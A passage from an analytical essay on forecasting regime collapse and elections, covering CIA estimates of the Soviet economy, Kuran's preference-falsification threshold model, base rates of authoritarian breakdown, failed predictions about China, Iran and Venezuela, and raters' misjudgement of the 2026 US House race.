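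Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, disputes much of this. The CIA did believe in the late 1950s that the Soviet economy was catching up quickly. But in January 1964 it reported that annual growth had fallen from 6–10% in the 1950s to less than 2.5% in 1962 and 1963, and by 1966 specialists were calling the slowdown well known. In 1984 the agency estimated that Soviet output was 55% of America's, down from 58% in 1975. Trachtenberg thinks these estimates were probably too high, but not by a factor of three. That would put Soviet output below 20% of America's, and he doubts that so small an economy could have supported the Soviet military.

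Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, goes further and calls the agencies' record generally good. Berkowitz began his career at the CIA, but he quotes declassified documents. He says Moynihan relied on Turner's remark and never quoted an intelligence report. In 1977 the CIA warned that the Soviet Union could no longer grow by adding ever more labour and capital. In April 1989 its analysts wrote that Gorbachev's policies could threaten the stability of the system and provoke a coup. In April 1991 they described an economy in a downward spiral and listed a hardline coup among the possible outcomes. On 17 August 1991 analysts warned in the president's daily briefing that hardliners might act soon, and the hardliners launched a coup the next day.

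The 1985 estimate is harder to defend. It predicted that the Soviet Union's social troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's political control or threaten economic collapse over the next five years. Berkowitz notes that the Soviet Union collapsed just after that period. But the estimate made the same forecast "for the foreseeable future", so the five-year limit doesn't fully excuse it. The agency also estimated that the Soviet economy grew by about 2% a year in the early 1980s, when growth was close to zero.

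The CIA recognised economic decline early, overstated the size and growth of the economy, and warned of political collapse only when it was near. Forecasting decline is not the same as forecasting collapse, and Berkowitz points out that a more ruthless leader might have held the Soviet state together for another ten or fifteen years, as Kim Jong-Il did in North Korea.

We can't infer much about whose stake led economists to overestimate the Soviet economy, because the error suited both hawks, who could use it as a reason to rearm, and sympathisers, who could use it as evidence that planning worked. Moynihan said the inflated figures exaggerated the Soviet threat and helped justify American military spending. Malia thought they had encouraged other scholars to describe Soviet society too favourably.

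Berkowitz attributes officials' surprise partly to their own policy. President George H. W. Bush had decided to deal with Gorbachev to the end, so his administration looked unprepared when Gorbachev's government fell. Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, considered the August briefing a serious warning, but Bush recalled that it gave no specific information about what would happen or when.

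### Discontent that nobody could see

The economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation that does not depend on experts' political sympathies. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. As a result, officials, foreign experts and even the regime's opponents can't tell how many people dislike the regime. A regime that most people privately hate may therefore seem unshakeable until a small event reveals its weakness.

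Kuran's main example was the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, and the Soviet Union also seems to have expected him to survive. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, made a strategic forecast in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in spring 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Lenin also underrated his own cause. Early in 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, he said in Switzerland that his own generation would probably die before the revolution came to Russia.

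Kuran's model describes how a person chooses which side to support in public. Let x be how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people they expect to support it publicly. The person switches to the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the benefit of belonging to the opposition, and f is the benefit of belonging to the government's side. These benefits include safety, favours and company, and each grows as its side gets larger. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person rarely decides it. The more someone dislikes the regime, the smaller the opposition they are willing to join.

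Everyone therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had set out this idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). For example, two towns might each have ten people, none of them protesting. In each town, one person with a threshold of 1 then loses their fear and goes out to protest alone.

| | Thresholds before | Protesters before | Protesters after one person goes out alone |
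|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Town B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 |

In Town A, the first protester brings out the other person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring out the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are in the street. In Town B, nobody will join a lone protester, so the protest ends there. The towns differed by only one step in one person's threshold, and both were silent beforehand. An expert with no political preference and excellent sources might still have failed to tell them apart.

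Real crowds may be easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes such chain reactions depend less on small differences. For example, if one of the people in Town B with a threshold of 2 joined the lone protester on a whim, everyone else would follow.

The 1992 essay in The New York Review of Books objects that a theory like this can predict anything or nothing. This is a fair objection, because nobody can measure thresholds in a dictatorship beforehand, and afterwards one can explain any outcome by choosing thresholds that fit it. But the theory implies that revolutions should surprise people on every side, and a survey of East Germans taken four months after their regime fell is consistent with that. Asked whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution, 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said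 it had been a total surprise.

The theory fits Eastern Europe better than Russia, where, as White notes, few ordinary people took part in the events of 1991. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that even in 1989 communist establishments mostly brought themselves down, though a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks he underrates the opposition. But officials can hide their opinions too. In 1977 Levin predicted that change would come from model Soviet functionaries who obeyed orders and denounced dissidents while privately admitting the truth about their country. They would rise through the party until they realised they no longer had to pretend. He suggested 14 July 1989 as the date, "for neatness' sake".

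Preference falsification can explain why specialists missed the timing of the collapse, but not why so many ruled out a collapse altogether. Some evidence of weakness was public, including Feshbach's mortality figures and the testimony of émigrés, whom many Western scholars dismissed as unrepresentative. And if nobody could observe how many citizens and officials had lost faith in the regime, specialists had no good reason to be confident that it was strong. Yet those Tetlock questioned in 1988 were often wrong even when they were at least 80% sure.

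## Do opponents of authoritarian regimes predict their fall too early?

Since 1991, critics of the remaining dictatorships have often predicted collapses that did not happen. Wishful thinking may have misled them, or they may have drawn too simple a lesson from the Soviet Union, which looked secure until shortly before it broke up. To judge whether they predict collapse too early, we first need to know how often authoritarian regimes fall.

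### How long authoritarian regimes last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists the 280 authoritarian regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime ends when it loses an election and lets the winner take office, when it is removed by force and the next government follows different rules, or when the ruling group changes the rules so much that a different group takes over.

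The median regime lasted 14 years, so if the risk of falling was the same every year, it was just under 5% a year. The 280 regimes were in power for 4,587 years in total, so even if all of them had ended, the rate would have been only 6.1% a year. Many were still in power in 2010, so 5% is a reasonable round figure. If the yearly risk is a constant r, a regime's chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

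| Yearly risk of falling | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (monarchies) | 98% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% (rough average) | 95% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| 13% (military regimes) | 87% | 25% | 3% | under 1% |

A forecast each January that an average regime will fall within the year is wrong 19 times out of 20. But a 5% risk each year adds up to a 92% chance of falling within fifty years, so a forecast that the regime will last for ever will probably prove wrong too.

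Opponents usually want democracy, which comes less often than the fall of a regime. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another dictatorship. Rulers fall more often than regimes. They lost office after about seven years on average, and the regime survived their departure about half the time. "Assad will fall" and "the regime will fall" are therefore different forecasts, with different odds.

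A dictator's death seldom brings down the regime. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that coups occurred in the year of a dictator's death in 6% of cases, compared with 32% when dictators left power in other ways.

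These rates depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use a lower threshold than Geddes and colleagues, who count one Iranian regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues also count breaks in 1941, when Britain and the Soviet Union invaded, and in 1953, when a coup with CIA support removed an elected prime minister. For the country-years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, democracies included, while Geddes and colleagues count 487. A forecast that "the regime" will fall within ten years could be right by one definition and wrong by the other.

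Regime breakdowns also come in waves. Djuve and colleagues find that between 1% and 5% of the world's regimes broke down in any given year between 1880 and the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. Geddes and colleagues note that 16 countries had communist governments in 1988, and that eleven of those regimes fell in the next few years. If each had an independent 5% risk of falling each year, we would expect only about two to fall in three years. The average rate is therefore a poor guide during a wave, when a forecaster who predicts many breakdowns may do much better than one who predicts few.

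### China, Cuba and North Korea

In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the American lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the People's Republic would fall within five years, perhaps ten. When the Communist Party was still in power at the end of 2011, he admitted in *Foreign Policy* magazine that he had been wrong, moved the date to 2012 and told readers to bet on it. Tetlock found other experts defending failed forecasts in the same way, by saying that the event would still happen a little later. Chang's original forecast was bold but not absurd, since an average regime has about a 40% chance of falling within ten years. Naming a single year was much bolder. Chang is a harsh critic of the Party, but neither forecast shows that he wanted a collapse, and a critic may also dread the chaos that could follow.

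David Shambaugh, an American scholar of the Chinese Communist Party, argued in 2008 that the Party was adapting. In March 2015 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the endgame of communist rule had begun, citing, among other signs, rich Chinese moving abroad and harsher repression under Xi Jinping. He gave no date and expected a long decline, so the Party's survival more than eleven years later does not strictly prove him wrong. A constant dislike of the Party can't explain why his forecast changed, but new evidence might, or disappointment with a Party he had hoped would reform.

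Andrew Nathan, a political scientist and human rights advocate who had helped publish secret documents about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, made a forecast that ran against his own hopes. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), he recalled that many observers had expected the Chinese Communist Party to collapse after the crackdown, and argued that it had instead become more durable. Successions had become more orderly, merit counted for more in promotions, state institutions had become more specialised, and citizens had more ways to complain. He found it disturbing that authoritarian rule might be viable even in a modern economy. Ten years later he wrote that more observers than at any time since 1989 thought this resilience was reaching its limits, but the Party is still in power.

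Cuba lost its Soviet aid in 1991, and its economy shrank by about a third. Andres Oppenheimer, a journalist at the *Miami Herald*, published *Castro's Final Hour* in 1992, but Fidel Castro stayed in office until 2008 and died in 2016 with his party still in power.

Many American officials and scholars expected North Korea to collapse as East Germany had. General Gary Luck, who commanded US forces in South Korea, told Congress in 1996 that the question was how and when the country would disintegrate, not whether. Most members of a panel the CIA convened in 1997 doubted the regime could continue as it was for more than five years. Commanders and intelligence officers also have the stake described earlier, in which missing a collapse hurts them more than a false alarm does.

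The economist Nicholas Eberstadt expected North Korea to fail, and in *Hastening Korean Reunification* (1997) he urged the United States and its allies to bring unification forward because delay would make it costlier. The same year, another economist, Marcus Noland, argued in *Why North Korea Will Muddle Through* that the regime needed only modest help to survive and that its neighbours had good reasons to provide it. The regime survived, as Noland predicted. But the two men also disagreed about how much outside support it could count on, so Eberstadt's preference for early unification need not explain his error.

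When Kim Jong-il died in December 2011, Victor Cha, who had advised President George W. Bush on Korea, wrote in the *New York Times* that "North Korea as we know it is over". He expected the regime to collapse within weeks or months. The regime survived, as regimes usually do when a dictator dies in office, and Kim's son was still in power more than a decade later.

### The Arab uprisings and Syria

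Protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010 brought down its president within a month and Egypt's a few weeks later. Most specialists on the Middle East had expected the region's rulers to last. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (2011), the political scientist Gregory Gause included himself among them. He had argued in 2005 that the United States should not promote democracy in the Arab world, partly because its authoritarian allies there were likely to remain stable. He later called that judgement "spectacularly wrong".

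Gause blames assumptions that had held for forty years. Scholars assumed that Arab armies would never abandon their rulers, because the armies had put down earlier revolts. They expected economic reform to create a wealthy class that would defend the regime, but in Egypt and Tunisia the new tycoons became targets of public anger. They also believed that Arabs no longer identified strongly with Arabs in other countries, so few expected a revolt in one country to set off others.

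Gause adds that most of his colleagues supported American efforts to encourage political reform more than he did. If so, they failed to expect a change they wanted, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. Like the Sovietologists whom Lipset and Bence describe, they had spent their careers explaining why the regimes survived. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab uprisings* disputes the charge, arguing that popular protest and civil society had long been major research subjects. Scholars who knew that people were angry may still have had no way to tell when those people would act.

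Several observers then overcorrected, most clearly in Syria, where protests against President Bashar al-Assad turned into a civil war. In August 2011 the United States called on Assad to step aside, so its officials' preference was public. That December Frederic Hof, a State Department official, told Congress that the regime was the equivalent of a "dead man walking". Geddes and colleagues had compiled the base rate and had no declared stake in the outcome, yet their 2014 paper described the Syrian regime as "falling as we write".

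Assad's regime fell in December 2024, thirteen years after Hof's testimony. By then, Lynch (2024) writes in *The Arab Uprisings Never Ended*, many people had assumed that Assad would keep his grip on power and that the opposition's cause was effectively finished. Arab governments had readmitted Syria to the Arab League the year before. Observers who had opposed Assad throughout could therefore have expected his fall too early in 2011 and too late in 2024. Their preference was the same in both years, but the military situation had changed, and they seem to have assumed each time that it would last.

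Gause did better with a conditional forecast. In 2011 he wrote that Assad would probably keep power if officers from his own Alawite sect and other minorities stayed loyal, but that officers could bring the regime down if they came to see the army as a tool of one family. Geddes and colleagues also warned, based on their data, that most of the region's regimes would survive and that few of those that fell would be replaced by democracies. By 2014 two thirds had survived, and of the four that had fallen, only Tunisia's had been replaced by a democracy.

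In *The Next Arab Uprising* (2018), Marwan Muasher, a former foreign minister of Jordan, warned that "even larger storms will come" unless Arab leaders quickly struck new bargains with their citizens. Within six months, the rulers of Algeria and Sudan had lost office after mass protests. Muasher's wording shows that he wanted reform and was addressing the people who could carry it out. If they had followed his advice, his warning would have looked mistaken.

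### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

Around 2016 the Russian analyst Lilia Shevtsova, a critic of President Vladimir Putin, argued that experts on Russia were repeating the Sovietologists' mistake by taking the system's survival for granted, as Democracy Digest reports. Many more people took up the idea after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Later that year the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 167 experts, and 40% expected Russia to break up internally by 2033. That forecast can't be scored until then, and the published results don't separate experts who hoped for a breakup from those who feared one in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

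Others looked at the record of earlier dictators. In *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview with the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, Frantz explained that personalist dictators, who have no strong party or army to restrain them, are most vulnerable in their early years. Those who have ruled for twenty years, as Putin had, are most likely to leave power by dying in office, and their regimes survive them about 80% of the time. Frantz's co-author made clear that supporters of democracy would not want this result. According to the summary of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die*, the advanced age of many dictators seems hopeful at first but offers "little hope" of reversing the spread of authoritarian rule.

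### Iran and Venezuela in 2025 and 2026

Iran lost a twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, and that winter its currency collapsed and protests spread across the country. In January 2026, Karim Sadjadpour, an Iranian-American policy analyst, and Jack Goldstone, a sociologist who studies revolutions, published *Is the Iranian Regime About to Collapse?* Goldstone's theory lists five conditions for a successful revolution: a fiscal crisis, divided elites, a diverse opposition, a convincing story of resistance and a favourable international situation. They judged that Iran met nearly all five for the first time since 1979, and called its government a "zombie regime" kept in power only by lethal force. But they also reported that no senior commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's most powerful armed force, had defected.

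On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Bettors on the website Polymarket quickly put high odds on the regime's fall. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) describes the percentages as shares of gamblers, but they are prices, which work roughly as probabilities.

| Date of price | Event | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
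| 28 February 2026 | Regime collapses by the end of 2027 | 55% |
| 4 May 2026 | Regime falls before 2027 | 19% |
| 8 June 2026 | Regime collapses by the end of 2027 | 13% |
| 8 June 2026 | Regime falls by the end of June | 1% |

The May price comes from Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?*, which also reports what some specialists expected. On 11 March the security scholar Daniel Byman called regime change "possible but unlikely". In May, current and former American officials told the *Washington Post* that they saw little sign of a mass uprising or serious splits in the security forces. The United States was at war with Iran, so a hopeful bias would have led them to see more such signs.

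The regime survived under a new Supreme Leader, and by November The Jerusalem Post's *Between Israel and US elections* noted that the United States and Israel had had to acknowledge its resilience. Its survival suggests that people betting money can overreact to the first day of a war, or that a good forecast changes quickly in a crisis. One case does not show that 55% was too high, particularly as that bet runs until the end of 2027. Nobody recorded which outcome the bettors wanted.

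Good Authority's *Why Washington keeps misreading Iran* (August 2026) argues in hindsight that killing leaders was unlikely to bring the regime down, because elected bodies, clerics, factions and the security establishment share power. This is plausible, but Byman's judgement is better evidence of foresight because he gave it before the outcome was known. In the same month, the Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* warned that time was not on the side of Iran's new leaders. That forecast has no deadline, so it could not be proved wrong however long the regime survived.

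On 30 April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó announced the "final phase" of a campaign to end President Nicolás Maduro's rule. Two months earlier Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, had said he was confident Maduro's days were numbered. Both men openly wanted Maduro gone, and both were too early. Maduro stayed in power for nearly seven more years, until American forces captured him in January 2026.

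Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The coding rules of Geddes and colleagues normally treat a successor from the ousted ruler's inner circle as a change of leader, not of regime. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) lists Rodríguez and the generals among the main holders of power. In October she promised elections without setting a date (Montero, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*). When *The New Yorker* asked whether she would run, she answered "I don't know" (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026). A 2025 forecast that Maduro would soon fall was therefore correct, but a forecast that his regime would end has not come true so far.

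American policy shows that a government can be hostile to a regime without wanting it to fall. Kritik Bakış's *The Myth of Authoritarian Stability in the Middle East* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called Rodríguez's succession a "perfect scenario" for Iran. He wanted a more cooperative ruler in Iran, which did not require the regime to fall.

### Exiles and dissidents

Exiles have more at stake than any foreign expert. If the regime falls, they can go home, recover property or take office, and if it lasts, they may die abroad. They also speak the language and have relatives in the country. Machiavelli warned rulers five hundred years ago, in his *Discourses on Livy*, that exiles want so badly to return that they believe many false things and deliberately add others. He was describing both wishful thinking and strategic forecasting, and he thought a ruler who relied on exiles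 would waste money or come to ruin.

Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, has lived in exile since the revolution. During the war of June 2025 he declared that the Islamic Republic had reached its end and was collapsing, and called on Iranians to rise. He has said he wants to help Iran become a democracy, and perhaps to serve as a constitutional monarch. In private, he might have been just as hopeful or much less so. The Iranian revolution showed that Khomeini could predict victory in public while expecting defeat.

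Preference falsification gives opponents a reason to exaggerate, because a forecast of imminent collapse can persuade people that others will join a protest. In Town B of the earlier example, a false report that two people were already in the street would have brought out the whole town and made the exaggerated forecast come true. Rulers, by contrast, have a reason to make their regimes look permanent. The East German leader Erich Honecker said in January 1989 that the Berlin Wall could stand for another fifty or a hundred years, and it opened that November.

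Foreign governments may find it hard to discount such claims. Ahmad Chalabi was an Iraqi exile whose organisation gave the United States false reports about Saddam Hussein's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In 2004 he told a British newspaper that "what was said before is not important", because Saddam had gone. Those reports were claims about the present, not forecasts, but a forecaster with the same goal would have little reason to care whether their forecasts were accurate.

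Exiles may also err because some things are easier to learn from abroad than others. In his Persian essay *How Has the Islamic Republic Continued to Survive?*, the Iranian writer Hossein Arab (2026) notes that many predictions of the regime's fall have failed. He distinguishes the government's survival from its ability to govern, and from its armed forces' cohesion and willingness to defend it. A government can lose much of its ability to run the country and still have the means to hold power. Relatives on the telephone can describe power cuts, prices and angry neighbours, but they probably can't say what a Guards commander would do if ordered to shoot. Vahid Pourostad's Persian article *Why Has the Islamic Republic Not Fallen Yet?* argues that public discontent has never coincided with a split at the top or a failure of the forces of repression. An exile who hears accurate news about discontent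 but little about the army will predict the regime's fall too early, even without wishful thinking.

Nobody appears to have compared the forecasts of a large group of exiles with what happened. Florida International University has surveyed Cuban Americans in Miami since 1991 and has asked when they expect major political change in Cuba, so its polls could be used for this. Scoring respondents separately by the decade they left Cuba, or by whether they still have family there, would help to distinguish errors caused by hope from errors caused by outdated information.

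### The forecasts that people forget

Most of the famous failed forecasts concern China, Cuba, North Korea and Iran because their regimes lasted. This selection distorts the record. Suppose an analyst follows 100 regimes, each with a 5% yearly risk of falling, and predicts every year that each surviving regime will fall within five years. About 23% of those forecasts will come true. After thirty years, about 21 of the regimes will remain, and every forecast about them whose deadline has passed will have been wrong. Someone who examines only those 21 will miss all the correct forecasts, which concerned regimes that no longer exist. Few people go back to check who predicted the fall of a regime that has already gone.

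Choosing which forecasters to study causes a similar problem. The book *The Coming Collapse of China* attracts more readers, and later more mockery, than a scholar's estimate that the Party had a 70% chance of lasting the decade. Forecasts that a regime will survive also seldom have a date on which anyone can declare them wrong. Collecting memorable mistakes will therefore usually make opponents look like worse forecasters than they are.

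Tetlock's scored forecasts avoid this by counting every answer, and they show that experts of all kinds overestimated the chance of change. Many forecasts of collapse therefore probably come too early, but Tetlock's results don't show that opponents of a regime err more than its admirers or neutral observers. Testing that would require probabilities from all three groups for the same regimes, including ones that few outsiders care about.

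Statistical models can forecast regime breakdown and have no stake in the outcome. Djuve and colleagues applied logistic regression, which estimates how each factor multiplies the odds of an event, to regimes since 1789. Breakdown was more likely in poor countries, when growth was slow or negative, and in regimes that mix democratic and authoritarian features. Mixed regimes may be more vulnerable because they can't repress opponents as fully as a dictatorship can or satisfy them through elections as a democracy can. Low income was strongly related to popular uprisings in particular, while mixed institutions predicted coups and regime changes made by the rulers themselves.

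These factors change the odds of collapse without making it likely in any one year. For example, if a recession doubles the odds for a regime with a 5% annual risk, from 1:19 to 2:19, its chance of falling that year rises to about 9.5%. A critic who responds to such a recession by predicting collapse that year will still be wrong about nine times out of ten.

Even an accurate model will produce mostly false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. In 2010 Goldstone and colleagues published a model that distinguished countries heading for serious political instability from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80% accuracy. It relied mainly on the type of regime, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. The model covered civil wars and violent breakdowns of government as well as the fall of dictators, but the same arithmetic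 applies. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of the regimes that will fall and 80% of those that won't. If five regimes out of 100 are about to fall, it will flag four of them and also 19 that will survive. Only 17% of its warnings will be correct, so an analyst who predicted the fall of all 23 regimes would be wrong 19 times, even with no political bias.

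## Do election experts misjudge how strong incumbents are?

Election forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of a dictatorship's fall, because elections have a date, an official count and polls that roughly indicate the result in advance. The person or party in power also changes over time, which helps to separate experts' loyalty to one party from a belief that incumbents are hard to beat.

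### Forty-nine German experts

*Forecasting the Outcome of a National Election* (Andersson, Gschwend and colleagues, 2006) asked three groups to forecast each party's vote share five days before the German federal election of 18 September 2005. The Social Democrats and the Greens were in government, and Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats led the opposition. The groups were 49 experts from a working group of academics and practitioners who study elections, 62 students in Mannheim, and 71 students in Stockholm who knew little about German politics. Half of the students saw a chart of recent polls.

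The experts had the smallest average error, but their advantage was modest. In a comparison of medians, which a few wild guesses can't distort, the advantage was no longer statistically reliable against every other group. The chart substituted for much of an expert's knowledge. Among the Stockholm students, 77% of those who did not see it gave implausible forecasts, against 15% of those who did.

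The experts were also far too confident. Everyone was asked to give, for each party, a range they were 90% certain would contain the result. The experts' ranges were only about 3.5 percentage points wide on average, and 44% of them contained the result. The Mannheim students gave wider ranges, and more than 60% of them contained the result. The Stockholm students' ranges were as wide as 14 points, and more than 70% contained the result, though about a quarter of these students gave no range.

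The experts forecast the two governing parties quite accurately but overestimated the opposition Christian Democrats by about 6 points, more than any other group did. The error fairly clearly came from the published polls, which also had the Christian Democrats too high. The experts' forecasts differed from those polls by less than one point on average. Six polling firms agreed to within 1.5 points on every party, which probably made the polls look more trustworthy than they were. Experts of any political leaning who follow the same polls will share the polls' error.

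Andersson and colleagues did not ask the experts which party they preferred, because they feared the experts would then not return the questionnaire. We therefore can't tell whether Merkel's supporters overrated her more than her opponents did. The Mannheim students did state their preferences. Without the chart, those who favoured the left forecast about 3 points more for left-wing parties than those who favoured the right did. With the chart, the gap was no longer reliable. Good public information seems to reduce wishful thinking, and the experts had more of it than anyone.

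Wishful thinking can even improve voters' forecasts. Before the 2013 German election, a telephone survey asked 1,000 eligible voters to divide 100 points among the parties according to the result they expected. In *Wishful Thinking Can Improve Citizen Forecasting*, Riordan and Ganser found that people expected more for the party they supported, as usual, but that this made them more accurate because everyone else underestimated that party. For example, if a party wins 8% of the vote and neutral voters expected 5%, supporters who add 2 points out of hope are closer at 7%. Riordan and Ganser tested whether supporters were more accurate because they followed politics more closely, and that did not explain the advantage. They also ask whether the result was a coincidence, since they studied only one election.

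Among experts, too, a preference could push a forecast in the expected direction and still reduce the error.

### British experts, wrong in both directions

The Political Studies Association, the professional body for British political scientists, surveyed academics, pollsters and journalists before the 2016 European Union referendum. Nearly nine in ten thought Remain was more likely to win, but Leave won. In a similar survey by the association before the 2017 general election, the experts expected Theresa May's Conservative government to win a large majority. The Conservatives lost the majority they already had.

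The headline results did not separate the experts by how they meant to vote, so their preferences have to be inferred from the known politics of British academics. Most academics supported Remain, and far more backed Labour than the Conservatives. Wishful thinking could therefore explain why the experts overrated Remain in 2016, but not why they overrated the Conservatives in 2017. Both times, however, they overrated the government's side, and in 2017 they also agreed with the polls, most of which had the Conservatives well ahead.

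The forecasting researcher Andreas Graefe compared experts with polls and with "fundamentals" such as the state of the economy and how long a party has held the White House. He used 452 expert forecasts of the popular vote in the four American presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. The typical expert was 7% less accurate than an average of the polls on the same day. Most experts guessed correctly whether the polls were too high or too low, but tended to adjust by the wrong amount. Combining their forecasts with polls and fundamentals cut the experts' error by about a quarter. Graefe did not test whether Democrats and Republicans on the panel erred in different directions.

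### The race for the US House in 2026

American election handicappers have a longer record. The newsletters Cook Political Report and Sabato's Crystal Ball rate every seat in the House of Representatives as safe, likely or leaning for one party, or as a toss-up. All 435 seats were up for election on 3 November 2026. President Donald Trump's Republicans had a small majority, and the Democrats needed 218 seats to take control.

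The raters and the statistical modellers disagreed all summer. In June, Jain (2026), in *The experts are wrong about 2026*, complained that both newsletters rated more seats as leaning Republican than Democratic, while his own model gave the Democrats an 86% chance of winning the House. In September, Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) argued that raters rely too much on local factors such as candidate quality and too little on national ones such as the president's approval rating. Ten days later Morris (2026), in *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats*, converted the ratings into probabilities and found that they gave the Democrats an even chance of winning the House, while he put their chance at 98%.

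The raters then moved slowly toward the Democrats. On 19 October a Cook analyst predicted a Democratic gain of 10 to 20 seats, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026). A day later Kondik (2026), in *The House*, expected the Democrats to get close to the 235 seats they won in 2018, and perhaps more. By 30 October Cook had raised its range to 12 to 25 seats, according to Political Wire's *A Dozen More House Races Move Toward Democrats* (2026).

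| Date | Forecaster | Democratic seats expected |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Jain's model | 229 |
| 8 September | Brookings commentary | about 240 to 245 |
| 18 September | Three raters, read literally | 218 |
| 18 September | Morris's model | 238 |
| 20 October | Crystal Ball | close to 235 |
| 30 October | Cook | 227 to 240 |
| Result by 22 November | | at least 258 |

The Democrats won their largest House majority since 1992. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reported their 258th seat after a Republican incumbent lost in North Carolina. Cook's best case for the Democrats was a gain of 25 seats, but they gained at least 43.

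Everyone in the table underestimated the Democrats. Morris's model gave the most confident forecast of who would control the House, but its median was still 20 seats below the result. The day before the vote, the Crystal Ball favoured the Democrats to win the House easily, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Favored to Capture House and Senate* (2026). Two days after the vote, Kondik admitted in *Notes on the State of a Wipeout* that the newsletter had thought its final ratings bold for the Democrats but "should have gone bigger". The raters overrated the president's party in 2026, but so did people who had spent months accusing them of this.

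### How raters have treated the president's party

One election is little evidence, but Morris had also looked at earlier ones. He took Cook's ratings 45 days before the midterm elections of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022 and counted how often the president's party won the seats in each category. Cook doesn't publish a probability with each rating, so Morris assigned 50% to a toss-up, about 70% to a lean and 90% to a likely seat. Comparing these probabilities with the results gives an error for each category, which is positive when the rating overestimated the president's party.

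| Cook's rating | Seats | Chance for the president's party | Share it won | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely president's party | 69 | 90% | 88% | +2 points |
| Leans to president's party | 86 | 70% | 78% | −8 points |
| Toss-up | 131 | 50% | 33% | +17 points |
| Leans to other party | 37 | 30% | 5% | +25 points |
| Likely other party | 73 | 10% | 0% | +10 points |

Across these 396 seats the average signed error is about +8 points, or 33 seats over the four elections, roughly eight in each. Cook was, if anything, too cautious about seats where it gave the president's party a slight edge, but it overestimated the party's chances in toss-ups and in seats that leaned the other way. The Crystal Ball and a third rater, Inside Elections, had nearly the same record, and the president's party also won only a third of their toss-ups.

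The raters overrated the president's party under both Democratic and Republican presidents, so a fixed preference for either party can't explain the error. A rater who wanted Democrats to win would have overrated the president's party in 2010, 2014 and 2022, when a Democrat was president, but underrated it in 2018, when a Republican was. In 2018, however, Cook rated 28 Republican-held seats as toss-ups, and the Republicans lost 23 of them. Without those 28 seats, the president's party still won only about 37% of the toss-ups, nearly all of which came from years with a Democratic president.

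The 396 seats are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because results in the same year may be correlated. If the toss-ups were independent, one party's share of the 131 would typically miss 50% by about 4 points through luck alone, and a 17-point miss would be almost impossible. A modest correlation of 0.2 between seats in the same year raises the typical miss to about 12 points, by Grimmer and colleagues' formula, which makes a 17-point miss unremarkable. The record also covers only four elections, and they don't all point the same way. Kondik recalls that the Republicans, then out of power, fell short of the Crystal Ball's expectations in 2022.

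Timing explains part of the pattern. In a midterm year the president's party almost always loses ground between the summer and the vote. To account for this, FiftyPlusOne, the polling site that Morris runs, adds about 1.7 points to the opposition's expected lead at the end of July. A rater who accurately describes a race as it stands in September will therefore overrate the president's party in November. But the remaining drift should be small by the last week, and on 30 October Cook still thought the Democrats could win at most about 240 seats.

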